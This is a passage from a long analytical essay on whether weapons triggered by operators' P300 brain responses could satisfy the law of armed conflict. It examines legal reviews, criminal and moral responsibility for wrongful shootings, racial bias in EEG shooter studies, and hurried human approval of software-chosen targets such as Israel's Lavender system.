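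The P300 helps with spotting the launcher, the stage where software has improved most. A design that takes only this response from the operator keeps the part of their work that is easiest to replace. Better software could instead give people more time for the rest of their work. The UCSD analysts spent an average of 41 minutes watching image chips flash past. If a vision model did that first sort, an analyst could spend the same 41 minutes looking at about 250 flagged places for ten seconds each.

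## Whether the law of armed conflict allows targeting by brain response

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, requires attackers to ask questions such as whether the people at a flagged place are fighters and who lives next door. An analyst can't settle these questions from a P300, but has time to consider them if given ten seconds to look at the place. No treaty deals specifically with brain signals, so lawyers have to apply general rules that governments wrote with ordinary soldiers in mind.

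### The rules on choosing targets

Most of the rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only fighters and military objects. Appearance can be a poor guide to who may be attacked, because civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and enemy soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier with raised hands still looks like an enemy soldier, so he could evoke a P300 in an operator searching for enemy soldiers.

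The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage, so it allows some civilian deaths. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city may justify a risk to a nearby farmhouse, while destroying an empty lorry probably would not. Someone applying the rule has to estimate both the harm and the advantage, and an EEG score doesn't provide either estimate.

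Attackers must also take precautions. They must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances, so a commander planning tomorrow's strike must do more checking than a soldier under fire.

Article 36 of the protocol applies earlier, when a state develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. States usually keep the results secret. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the rules of distinction and proportionality bind it as customary law, and the Pentagon reviews the legality of its new weapons.

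A weapon that nobody can aim at a particular target is unlawful in itself, so it can fail a legal review before anyone has misused it. A rifle is lawful, although shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. The main legal dispute about brain signals is whether a neural trigger is more like the rifle or the weapon that nobody can aim.

### Koecke's argument against the neural trigger

Koecke reviews two versions of a remote-controlled vehicle armed with a machine gun, much as a government lawyer would under Article 36. One has an active interface, so the soldier fires by imagining a button press. The other has a reactive interface that works as a neural trigger. The soldier in Koecke's example has a brain implant, but nearly all of the argument would apply to an EEG cap.

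Koecke thinks that either interface makes the soldier part of a weapon system, but not a weapon. Even a soldier with a gun fused to one hand would still be a person using a gun, and a soldier with a brain interface can disconnect. But the soldier is part of the system because an enemy who captured the vehicle couldn't fire its gun without the soldier's brain, whereas an enemy could fire a captured rifle. Koecke concludes that the soldier is both a combatant and a "means of warfare", so the review has to cover the soldier's brain responses as well as the gun.

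A rifle with a fingerprint lock would also be useless to an enemy, but few people would call its owner a means of warfare. Whether the operator counts as one matters less than it seems to, because the vehicle, the decoder and the gun would need a review either way, and the reviewers could hardly assess them without asking what makes the gun fire.

The active interface passes the review because the soldier can hesitate and look around before firing. Koecke borrows an example from Noel Sharkey, in which a man without a uniform fires a rifle near some soldiers and looks hostile, but has just shot a wolf that took one of his goats. A soldier with the active interface might realize this before firing, but with the reactive interface, the gun could fire as soon as the soldier's brain responded to the man.

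The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the protocol. Koecke treats it as shorthand for whether people can make a weapon follow the rules on choosing targets, rather than as an extra rule. That depends on how predictable the weapon is, because soldiers who intend to attack only lawful targets must be reasonably certain that the weapon will attack only those.

An army could try to show this by testing the soldier on simulated scenes. A computer would record which scenes produced brain responses that would have fired the gun, and the soldier would then judge the same scenes with time to think. If the two sets of answers nearly always matched, the army could argue that the soldier's brain responses were reliable.

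Koecke rejects this because the duty of constant care continues after testing ends. During an operation, the army could still take the obvious precaution of letting the same soldier decide consciously. Good test results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a run of 300 scenes without a mistake is compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. At five pictures a second, a soldier sees 18,000 pictures in an hour, so an error rate of 1% would mean 180 mistakes.

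The soldier therefore has to be able to supervise the weapon while it is in use. Koecke takes three elements of such control from a comparative study by a scholar named Kwik and applies them to the reactive interface:

| Element | What the soldier needs | Does the reactive interface allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | To understand the operation, what makes the gun fire, and when their own brain responses tend to be wrong | Yes, after enough testing |
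| Weaponeering | To choose whether the weapon suits the situation | Yes |
| Context control | To adjust settings, such as a limit on the number of targets, and to call off an attack | Only in part, because the soldier can't cancel a shot once their brain has responded |

Koecke argues that the reactive interface is unlawful in itself because it gives soldiers no veto. Without one, they can't be sure that the gun will fire only at lawful targets, so in Koecke's view the interface violates distinction and proportionality in its normal use.

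Gielas gives another reason to doubt that such a weapon could be predictable. A decoder has to interpret sometimes ambiguous brain activity, so after an accidental killing it may be hard to tell whether the soldier's intention, a malfunction or a flaw in the decoder caused it. Koecke is mainly concerned with the soldier's subconscious, but EEG from a single showing is so noisy that the gun could fire at a harmless farmer even if the soldier's brain had not mistaken him for a target.

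Koecke also understates how badly the classifier can fail at distinction. The article cites median error rates of 5% to 12% from the HIVE experiment with armed and unarmed people. But the error that matters most under the principle of distinction is marking unarmed people as targets, and the rate for that error was 39%.

### Koecke's reply to the argument from speed

The law requires only feasible precautions, so an army might argue that modern combat leaves no time for a conscious decision. Koecke replies that if reactive interfaces are unlawful, the enemy can't lawfully use them either, so neither side falls behind. Koecke adds that an army that speeds up the fighting by using reactive interfaces can't then cite that speed as its reason for needing them.

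The first reply, a ban, would not slow down an enemy who ignored it or who used fully autonomous weapons, which Koecke thinks might turn out to be lawful. The second reply doesn't help an army whose enemy sets the pace, for example by firing many missiles at once.

A better reply is that software can now classify a picture before a P300 would begin, so Koecke's premise that the soldier's brain reacts to a target "much faster than any computer could" is no longer true. An army that needed the fastest possible reaction would use software instead of the brain, and could hardly claim that military necessity required a neural trigger.

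### Whether applying the law takes words

Noll (2014), in *Weaponising Neurotechnology*, makes the stronger claim that nobody can apply the law of armed conflict through unconscious brain responses. Noll compares the neural trigger with a system on a military jet that detects the ultraviolet light from an approaching missile and launches decoys. The jet's system only has to detect the missile, but a soldier who sees a person also has to work out that person's legal status. Noll doubts that anyone can do this unconsciously at the speed a neural trigger needs.

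Proportionality is harder still, because attackers have to imagine civilian losses that haven't happened yet and weigh them against a military advantage with no common unit. Noll argues that this takes imagination, reasoning and language. Armies have legal advisers talk to commanders because nobody can reduce distinction and proportionality to a computer script.

To show what would be lost, Noll imagines recording the brain activity, eye movements and spoken reasoning of legal experts while they judge simulated attacks. Programmers then build software that imitates the experts, who correct its mistakes until it is ready for use in a weapon. The software might give the same answers as the experts, but it would do so without the discussions in which lawyers explain themselves and change each other's minds.

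Koecke objects that soldiers in combat don't reason aloud either. The law leaves them a fairly broad margin of judgment, and official commentary on the protocol describes proportionality as a matter of common sense and good faith. This is a strong objection to the idea that every lawful decision requires reasoning in words. The fire officers who recognized what to do within seconds exercised judgment, and a soldier who sees a child may hold fire without putting the reason into words.

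Noll's claim is more plausible for the system around the soldier. Because people share a language, a commander can tell soldiers that a certain building is a hospital, and a soldier can report that the man with the rifle was shooting at a wolf. A soldier's P300 can reflect the commander's instruction, but nobody could learn from it that the man was shooting at a wolf.

Noll also argues, in the published abstract, that the law presupposes cognition "embodied in one single human being", an objection to any system that divides perception and decision between people and machines. DARPA-funded researchers have pooled the brain signals of several viewers and found that the group did better than one person. In such a group, no one person both sees the whole situation and decides. But Noll's argument is too broad, because it would also apply to artillery. For more than a century, forward observers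 have spotted targets for artillery commanders who couldn't see them, and nobody thinks this makes artillery incapable of following the law. The arrangement works because the observer can describe the target and the commander can ask questions.

According to Noll, an army could apply the law only if a person reviewed every targeting decision before the attack, although this would remove the time that the brain signal had saved. Noll expects reviewers to be reluctant to overrule the system because neuroscience seems objective and because they would be slowing the system down.

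### If the soldier is aware of the target

Koecke says that the soldier can't veto a shot because the brain signal comes before awareness. The evidence suggests that the P300 comes at about the same time as awareness or slightly later, so this part of the argument is probably wrong.

Most of the conclusion still holds even if the soldier is aware of the brain response. People are fully aware of flinching when a door slams, but connecting a gun to the flinch would be reckless. Similarly, if a soldier can't withhold the brain response that fires a weapon, knowing that the shot is coming gives the soldier no more control over it unless there is also a way to stop it.

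A soldier might still have time to cancel an attack. If a weapon needed a full second of EEG, as Columbia's classifier did, a soldier who became aware of the target after 0.3 seconds would have another 0.7 seconds to press a cancel button. At the two to five pictures a second that Koecke has in mind, one to four new pictures would appear in that time. The soldier might save a comrade they had recognized at once, but would be very unlikely to work out that a man had been shooting at a wolf.

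This design lacks a veto, but a designer could build a reactive interface with a second look that lets the soldier cancel. Koecke's conclusion is most secure for a weapon that gives the soldier no chance to do so.

Even that weapon might have lawful uses. Koecke's example is a machine gun that fires at people, but a neural trigger that launched interceptors at rockets over empty sea would very rarely put civilians at risk. If limits set in advance can amount to human control, as the philosopher Wood argues, a commander might lawfully use it there. Koecke acknowledges that some lawyers would assess precautions separately for each attack. In their view, a state could develop a neural trigger, but its soldiers would have to use it with constant care.

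A neural trigger may fire before the soldier has chosen anything, whereas artillery gunners choose their target before they fire. This difference remains even if, as an opponent of Koecke might add, nobody can call back an artillery shell either.

### Whether a conscious decision is always at least as good

Koecke's case against testing also depends on the claim that it is "impossible" for a reactive interface to follow the targeting rules better than an active one, because the soldier will at most do equally well. Koecke cites no experiment to support this claim, and no published trial of EEG target detection has tested it.

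The claim is plausible, since a soldier who decides consciously has all the information that the brain response reflects and more time to think. But people can talk themselves out of a correct first impression, and a frightened or vengeful soldier may fire at someone who would not have evoked a P300. Koecke also compares the reactive interface only with the same soldier acting alone. In several experiments, vision software combined with EEG has outperformed either alone, so a weapon that used both might make fewer mistakes than a soldier deciding consciously without software.

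Koecke doesn't need such a strong claim. An army could keep the neural trigger and its software but add a person who looks at each flagged picture and can only cancel the attack. Even if that person does the job badly, they can't cause a wrongful attack that the trigger alone would not have caused.

The HIVE figures show how much such a check might achieve. Suppose the system scans 100 armed and 100 unarmed people, detects every armed person, and wrongly marks 39 of the unarmed. Without a check, the weapon attacks 139 people, 39 of them unarmed. If a mediocre checker catches half of those mistakes and wrongly spares one armed person in ten, the weapon attacks about 110 people, about 20 of them unarmed.

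The check takes time and lets ten armed people go, and the law allows an army to weigh both when deciding what is feasible. The benefit could also disappear if designers relied on the checker and set the classifier to flag more people. But where there is time for a second look, the duty to take precautions is a good reason to require one, whether or not conscious decisions are always better.

### Systems that leave the decision to a person

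None of this makes image triage unlawful. Koecke objects to a shot that nobody can cancel, and Noll's exception covers systems in which a person reviews every target before an attack. An analyst who inspects a flagged place and reports a missile site has not attacked anything. The commander who later orders a strike must still follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

The EEG score can't replace the commander's checking. If the commander has a day to plan the strike, it would be feasible to have someone study the whole image, including the places the system never flagged.

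A system that only gives advice may still need an Article 36 review. Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022), in *Cyborg Soldiers*, argue that lawyers may have to review the accuracy of an interface that alerts soldiers to threats, especially if the alerts could influence decisions to attack. Koecke cites Justin McClelland, who similarly would review systems that analyse target data and provide a "target solution". By that standard, CT2WS would probably need a review if an army connected it to a gun crew's display. An analyst's triage tool would be a harder case, because days of other work might pass between the flag and an attack.

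Lubell and Al-Khateeb also warn that a person who is formally in the loop may merely carry out the computer's instructions. Their example is an interface that sends a warning straight into a soldier's brain, much as a comrade might shout "enemy to your left", so that the soldier turns and fires. They think it is unrealistic to expect soldiers to question a system designed to make them react faster. An EEG cap sends nothing into the brain, so its user can't mistake the computer's conclusions for their own thoughts. But a soldier who fires at every highlighted clip has the same legal problem, because the duty to verify targets depends on what the soldier actually checks, whatever the display would have allowed.

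Interfaces could also help people follow the law. Gielas suggests using brain signals to detect when one soldier is overloaded and pass a decision to another who is under less stress. The second soldier would still make the decision consciously, so the objections to the neural trigger would not apply.

### The American standard

The United States has its own policy on human control, separate from the treaties. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version on January 25, 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It was still the policy in mid-2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put similar wording into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI,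 Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The wording is deliberately vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no single level of human judgment fits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping the wording without clarifying it.

The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't apply to an analyst's triage tool or to CT2WS as DARPA tested it. It would apply to a weapon that fired on a brain signal.

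A weapon with a neural trigger would fit badly with the directive's rules on interfaces. These rules are meant to help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions" about attacking targets, and they require the interface to show clearly what the operator has to do and what the system will do. The operator of such a weapon doesn't do anything to start an attack and may not have decided to attack.

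The same problem would arise if software chose a target and the weapon waited for the operator's P300 as confirmation. The P300 alone should not meet the directive's standard, because it would show only that the operator's brain had picked out the target as relevant, while the directive requires judgment about the use of force. The weapon might still meet the standard, since the directive doesn't say an operator must approve each target. The Pentagon could argue that a commander had exercised enough judgment by limiting where and when the weapon could fire, in which case the P300 would be irrelevant to whether the weapon met the standard.

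A brain signal could also affect how much scrutiny the weapon receives. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this approval. If a developer could persuade the Pentagon that a P300 counts as selecting a target, a weapon triggered by one would avoid the senior review. Tan wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A clearer definition could state that an operator selects a target only by a deliberate act.

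### The talks in Geneva

International rules on autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the treaty's members decide by consensus, and Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the states agreed on November 21 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding.

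That decision sets no standard of human control, so nobody can yet say whether a neural confirmation would meet one. If future rules only require a human to "confirm" each target, an army could claim that a P300 is a confirmation. That claim would be much harder to make if the rules required a person to have enough time and information to assess the target, and to approve the attack by a deliberate act.

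States could also regulate brain interfaces directly. Gielas points out that a 1995 protocol to the same convention banned lasers designed to blind people but did not restrict other military lasers. A similar protocol could bar brain interfaces from directly controlling weapons without restricting their medical uses. It would ban the neural trigger, but also the active interface that Koecke considers lawful. And it might not cover a gunner who pulls an ordinary trigger because a screen shows that someone else's brain has confirmed the target.

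## Who answers for an attack that began with an unendorsed brain response

Banning neural triggers would not settle who is to blame if one killed the wrong person. Suppose an operator views five pictures a second from an armed, remote-controlled vehicle, looking for men with rifles. One picture shows a farmer with a hoe on his shoulder. The operator's brain responds, and the classifier's score passes the threshold for a target.

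If the system doesn't give the operator a second look at the picture, the gun fires one second after the picture first appeared. By then the operator has seen four more pictures. They may have noticed a man carrying something long, but they have not formed a view about whether it was a rifle, let alone whether to shoot him. The brain response is unendorsed, meaning the operator has had no chance to accept or reject it as a reason to act.

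If the system gives the operator a second look, the stream stops, the picture comes back, and the gun fires only if the operator presses a button. Suppose the operator studies the picture for three seconds, mistakes the hoe for a rifle, and presses the button. The farmer dies in both cases, but the operator plays a very different part in his death.

### A voluntary act and a guilty mind

Criminal law usually sets two requirements for punishing someone for a killing. The person must have acted voluntarily or failed in a duty to act, and must have had a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to kill. White (2008) argues in *Brave New World* that a brain-interface weapon could make both hard to prove. White's main example is wilful killing, a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. Prosecutors must show that the accused killed a person,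 such as a civilian, while knowing that the Geneva Conventions protected that person.

An operator who presses a button has clearly acted, so the dispute would be about their state of mind, which courts routinely assess. An honest belief that the farmer was a fighter with a rifle could be a defence. If the operator pressed without really looking, a prosecutor could allege recklessness, which White says international tribunals have accepted for some crimes of this kind.

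If the operator does not take a second look before the weapon fires, a court might reasonably doubt that they performed a conscious act. White points out that a weapon could fire when the operator's brain recognizes an object, before it has worked out whether that object is a fighter. The Rome Statute gives little help because it does not define the required act. Its drafters prepared a definition but dropped it because they could not agree how far to punish people for failing to act.

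White says the law requires an act because courts have had no way to prove what someone was thinking, and because it would be unfair to imprison people for bad thoughts they never acted on. Courts have not had to choose between these reasons, but a weapon that records brain activity could force them to. If the requirement existed only because thoughts could not be proved, a prosecutor might argue that the EEG recording could take the place of an act.

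But the recording would be poor evidence, because a careful operator who was about to reject the picture could have produced the same response. White also expects disputes over whether a court could use the recording, because the Rome Statute protects the accused from having to testify against themselves.

White's discussion of the guilty mind relies on an experiment by the physiologist Benjamin Libet. People watched a dot move round a clock face, flexed a wrist whenever they felt like it, and reported where the dot had been when they first became aware of the intention to move. Their brain activity began to change about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported intention came about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet thought that people could still veto the movement in the remaining time, but White worries that a brain-controlled weapon could fire before they did so.

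Libet's result is contested, and it fits the farmer case badly because it concerns the preparation of a movement that people chose to make, whereas a P300 is a response to a picture. The operator has a simpler defence that doesn't depend on any theory of free will. The gun fired without requiring a decision to shoot, so the operator may never have intended to shoot the farmer.

These problems remain legally unresolved. In 2019, Afina called for research on how brain interfaces would affect the mental element in war crimes. Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, still list criminal liability and command responsibility among the difficult questions.

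### Moving the blame up the chain of command

If courts could not convict operators, White argues, armies would have a reason to develop weapons that let them escape punishment for war crimes. White's remedy is to widen command responsibility, the rule that makes superiors liable for crimes by the people under them. At present, prosecutors have to show three things:

- The accused was the superior of the person who committed the crime.
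- The accused knew about the crime, or had information that should have made them suspect it.
- The accused did not take appropriate measures to prevent it.

White would extend liability to the officers who approve a weapon and to senior civilian developers who know its secret test results. The operator is only the last of many people involved, and the fault may lie in the software, a sensor or an unusual feature of the operator's brain. Developers who risked prosecution would also have a reason to make their weapons more predictable. White cites the Zyklon B case, in which a court convicted the suppliers of a poison gas used in Nazi camps, as a precedent for trying civilians.

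Noll objects that this remedy is inconsistent with the problem it is meant to solve, because command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the operator had no guilty mind, they committed no crime, and their commander is not liable under this rule. Noll is right about the rule as it stands. White says the rule must be expanded, but the proposal is closer to a new offence of approving or using a dangerously unreliable weapon.

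A prosecutor might not need a new offence for the worst cases. The Rome Statute already allows a court to convict someone who commits a crime through another person, even if that person is not criminally responsible. A commander who used the operator's brain responses to kill farmers could be guilty under this rule.

It would be harder to convict a commander who wanted to kill only fighters but knew that the weapon made mistakes. The statute treats a result as intended if the accused knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Suppose the weapon wrongly fires at 1% of unarmed people, and the vehicle passes 300 of them. On average it will shoot three, and if the errors are independent, the chance that it shoots at least one is

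1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The commander could reply that the law permits some civilian deaths that armies foresee. But that rule covers people near a lawful target, and here the gun was aimed at the farmer himself. No court has ruled on this argument in a case involving a brain-triggered weapon.

Developers are harder to hold liable because an engineer at a company is not the operator's superior and cannot order anyone to stop shooting. The Zyklon B suppliers knew that their gas was killing people in the camps, while an engineer may know only that a classifier has an error rate. Making liability depend on what developers know could also discourage them from testing, unless the law punished those who avoided finding out.

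### Whether the shot was the operator's action

Moral blame doesn't have to follow the criminal law, but it raises a similar question about what counts as an action. Lawyers often define an action as a "willed bodily movement", which leaves out everything people do through a brain interface. In *When Thinking is Doing*, Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu want the law to broaden this definition and treat most such acts like any others. Their proposal makes sense when a paralysed person deliberately uses brain signals to drive a wheelchair into someone. But a brain signal can also trigger an event without the person doing anything.

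*Doing Things with Thoughts* (Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues, 2018) uses a common theory of action to compare active and reactive interfaces with passive ones, which only monitor the brain, for example to detect tiredness. On this theory, an event is someone's action if their intentions cause it in the right way. A person can type with a reactive interface by paying attention to a letter on the screen, which evokes a P300 when it flashes. Choosing the letter is an action, because the person intended to choose it. Whatever a passive interface sets off is not an action, because the user didn't intend it.

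A neural trigger uses the same brain response as the typing system, but someone typing picks a letter before attending to it, while the operator attends to every picture and has not picked any of them when the response occurs. The operator intended to search for men with rifles but did not intend to select the farmer.

Steinert and colleagues discuss a well-known puzzle in which Bob intends to shoot a sheriff, and the thought makes him so nervous that his finger cramps and pulls the trigger. On the standard theory, the shooting was not Bob's action, even though he wanted the sheriff dead, because he did not control when it began. The operator has a better excuse than Bob because, unlike him, the operator had not intended to shoot a particular person.

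The shot at the farmer would not count as the operator's action under either stricter or looser theories. *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who requires that the person's intention accurately represent the movement and that the person guide it. The shot meets neither requirement. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and the Translation of Thought into Action* (2020) argues that nothing people do with present interfaces meets the conditions for intentional physical action. This view also excludes the shot, though it seems too strict for someone typing a message.

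The operator's feelings would be an unreliable guide to who is responsible. In one experiment that Steinert and colleagues cite, people felt considerable control over a virtual hand even though their brain interface did not work. According to *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* (2021), people in a German survey strongly supported holding users responsible for what they do through brain interfaces, while users tend to deny responsibility for failures and harm. An operator might therefore feel guilty about a shot they did not control, or deny responsibility for one they did control.

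### Endorsement, control and tracing

Even if the shot was not an action, the operator might be responsible for it in another way. Three philosophical accounts help work out how, and the second look matters in all of them.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people can endorse or reject their own desires. For example, an addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would not move them to act takes the drug against their own will. A P300 is not a desire, so the comparison is loose, but the operator could likewise accept or reject what their brain picked out. Without a second look, they can do so only after the farmer is dead. If they get a second look before the attack, they endorse the response by pressing the button, provided they have really looked.

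A lack of endorsement is not always an excuse. Many people would blame a parent who forgets a child in a hot car, even though the parent did not endorse the forgetting. Frankfurt's later work on action suggests a different test, which is whether the person is guiding what happens. A driver who lets a car roll downhill without touching the controls is still guiding it, because they are ready to step in. An operator with a cancel button and enough time to use it could guide an attack in the same way, but if the gun fires before they can respond, they are more like a passenger.

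In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is morally responsible for an action only if the process that led to it can recognize reasons, including moral ones, and produce different behaviour in response to at least some of them. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that they see themselves as the source of the behaviour it produces and accept that others may fairly blame them for it.

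The process that led to the farmer's death responds to some reasons. If the commander had told the operator to look for lorries, the hoe would probably have evoked a weaker response. But the process can respond to moral reasons in the wrong direction. A child running up to the farmer is a reason not to shoot, yet the movement might catch the operator's attention and raise the score. The operator may have made the process their own by agreeing to use it, but this doesn't make it respond better to reasons. A second look lets the operator use ordinary thinking to recognize both the hoe and the child.

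A defender of the neural trigger could say that operators respond to moral reasons in the long run, by taking off the EEG cap once they learn that the gun has shot farmers, but this can't protect the first farmer who is shot.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend Fischer and Ravizza's ideas to whole systems of people and machines. They set two conditions:

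- **Tracking:** the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what the system can do, and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Without a second look, the system fails the tracking condition, because its users do not want to kill farmers but it cannot reliably distinguish a hoe from a rifle. It could still meet the tracing condition if a commander knew the error rate and accepted responsibility for using the weapon anyway. Someone could then be blamed, although nobody had adequate control. Tracing could also fail if the engineer who understands the classifier knows nothing about the village, and the commander who knows the village wrongly thinks the classifier detects rifles.

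A second look improves tracking because the operator can recognize a hoe. The operator failed to do so here, but one mistake does not mean the system was out of control, since people make mistakes with ordinary rifles too. If operators regularly pressed the button for farmers, that would suggest a lack of control.

### The choice to wear the cap

The best reason to blame the operator is that they chose to use the system. They put on the cap, sat through the practice session that trained the classifier, and knew that the gun would fire on their brain's response. A reader of Mind Hacks' *Neuroweapons, war crimes and the preconscious brain* raised this objection to White's argument, pointing out that a bomber who uses a random trigger is still guilty of murder. Similarly, people blame drunk drivers for choosing to drive, even though they may be unable to brake in time.

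*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a literature review, reports that some ethicists compare users of brain interfaces with drivers, parents and dog owners, all of whom may have to answer for harm they did not intend. Most researchers in one survey also thought that users are responsible for what their interfaces do.

This argument can show that the operator took a wrongful risk, but not that they murdered the farmer. Unlike the bomber, who wants the bomb to kill someone, the operator wanted the gun to spare civilians. That makes them more like the drunk driver, whose crime is usually less serious than murder.

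The argument also requires that the operator knew about the risk and had a real choice. White thinks operators are unlikely to know how often such weapons make mistakes. If the army said the system "finds rifles", the operator had little reason to expect it to shoot a man with a hoe. A soldier under orders may have had no safe way to refuse. But an operator who saw the gun shoot two farmers, did not report it, and put the cap on again would deserve much more blame.

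Luck also affects who gets blamed. A second operator with the same training, orders and error rate, whose camera happened to pass over only empty fields, would have taken the same risk and killed nobody. *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces* warns that people who depend on these interfaces may seem to deserve more blame and punishment than others because of factors beyond their control. Blaming both operators equally for taking the risk would avoid some of this unfairness, but the law usually gives a harsher punishment to the one who kills someone.

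Other people are also responsible for their earlier choices. The commander chose to use the weapon, and the developers chose to build it without a step for a second look. If we blame the operator for an earlier choice, we should usually blame the commander and developers more, because they had more time and probably better information.

### When the response carries a bias

The operator's brain might respond to the farmer because of a prejudice that the operator sincerely rejects. Psychologists have studied something similar with a shooting game, which *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography* describes. Players see Black or White men against various backgrounds, each holding a gun or a harmless object such as a wallet or phone, and press one button to shoot or another to hold fire.

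Correll, Urland and Ito (2006), in *Event-related potentials and the decision to shoot*, recorded players' EEG during this game. *Anger, race, and the neurocognition of threat* summarizes the results for three early brain waves:

| Wave | Guns compared with harmless objects | Black men compared with White men |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Larger | No clear difference |
| P2 | Larger | Larger |
| N2 | Smaller | Smaller |

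Researchers associate a larger P2 with alertness to a threat and a larger N2 with holding back. On this interpretation, seeing a Black man affected the players' brains in some of the same ways as seeing a gun.

The players' decisions were also biased. According to the University of Colorado's *Police Officer's Dilemma*, players shoot armed men faster and more often if the men are Black. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* reports that players given 630 milliseconds to respond shoot more unarmed Black men than unarmed White men. When players have 850 milliseconds, the bias tends to appear in their reaction times instead.

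Later experiments have only partly repeated these findings. In *Pulling away from the trigger*, a large study, players were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed White men, but race made no difference for unarmed men. *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups* tested police officers and civilians with pictures of Arab and White men. Participants responded slightly faster and made slightly fewer errors when an armed man was Arab. Both studies measured decisions, so they don't show whether the brain responses in the 2006 experiment would replicate. Alexander et al. (2024), in *Oscillatory neural correlates of police firearms decision making in virtual reality*, note that this research often uses novices instead of police officers.

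No published trial appears to have compared false alarms between ethnic groups, so it is unclear whether an EEG cap would pick out more unarmed Black or Arab men. The 2006 experiment doesn't settle this, because its brain waves were averages over many pictures and come earlier than most of the P300. But a classifier like Columbia's uses the whole second of EEG after each picture, so it could learn from these earlier waves as well. If most of the armed men in the practice pictures came from one ethnic group, the classifier might also learn to treat the brain's response to that group as a sign of a target.

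If such a bias exists, a neural trigger would give the operator no chance to correct it. A second look might help, since even an extra fifth of a second seems to reduce wrongful shots in the game. But it might not remove the bias, because the operator could still see the hoe as a rifle when the picture came back. The developers would be better able to find the problem, by testing the system on unarmed people from different groups before anyone used it.

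### Dividing the remaining responsibility

Several people made decisions that contributed to the farmer's death, and each could be at fault for different reasons:

| Person | What they decided | What would make them blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who trained the classifier | Which practice pictures to use | Leaving out unarmed people with tools, or hiding how often the classifier mistook them for targets |
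| Whoever set the threshold | How strong a response counts as a target | Lowering it without considering how many more unarmed people the gun would shoot |
| The official who approved the system | Whether the tests were good enough | Approving it without separate results for unarmed people |
| The commander | Where to use it, and whether to require a second look | Sending it into farmland, or turning off the second look to save time |
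| The operator | Whether to wear the cap and, with a second look, whether to fire | Ignoring known mistakes, or pressing the button without looking |

The threshold is easy to overlook because it is a number in the software. If a classifier has an AUROC of 0.90, which is generous for EEG, and its scores for armed and unarmed men follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the armed men wrongly marks 3.5% of the unarmed ones. Lowering the threshold to catch 80% of the armed men raises that share to about 17%. If the vehicle passes 100 farmers, that change adds about 13 wrongful shootings. If this farmer's score lay between the two thresholds, he died because someone lowered the threshold, even if that person did it in an office a year earlier and had never heard of the village.

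These people don't have to share a fixed amount of blame. If the official approved a weapon they knew was unreliable and the commander then sent it into farmland, both could be fully responsible. If everyone acted carefully and the system still made a rare mistake, nobody would deserve punishment, although the state could owe the farmer's family compensation. The review of brain-interface ethics describes a similar proposal, which would settle who pays by treating unintended actions as flaws in the device.

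Giving the operator a second look at the flagged picture puts more of the responsibility on them, because they make the final decision. This is fair only if they have enough time and information to decide. In Lund University's *Neuroweapons place in a future war*, Noll describes a prototype that shows a soldier the flagged picture again, but still finds it hard to say who would be accountable. If the screen labels a farmer "hostile" and the army has told the operator that the system is almost never wrong, whoever wrote the label and whoever made that claim share the blame for the operator's mistake.

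## Whether a brain signal is better or worse than a hurried human approval

In neural confirmation, software picks a target and the attack goes ahead if the operator's brain responds to a picture of it. It is fairer to compare this design with human approval as armies practise it than with a careful officer who has an hour to study the target. The design looks reckless next to such an officer, but an army in a hurry may not allow that much time. Armies already have people approve targets that software has chosen, and some of those people have reportedly spent only seconds on each one.

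### Twenty seconds a target

The best-known account of hurried approval comes from Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, described an Israeli system that had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants. Before the war, the army allowed the assassination of a suspected militant only after a thorough assessment showed that the target was a senior Hamas operative, according to Fortune (2024). During the war, one source told Abraham, people often acted as a "rubber stamp". This source spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). Common Dreams quotes an officer called B., possibly the same person, who said the check took "just a few seconds".

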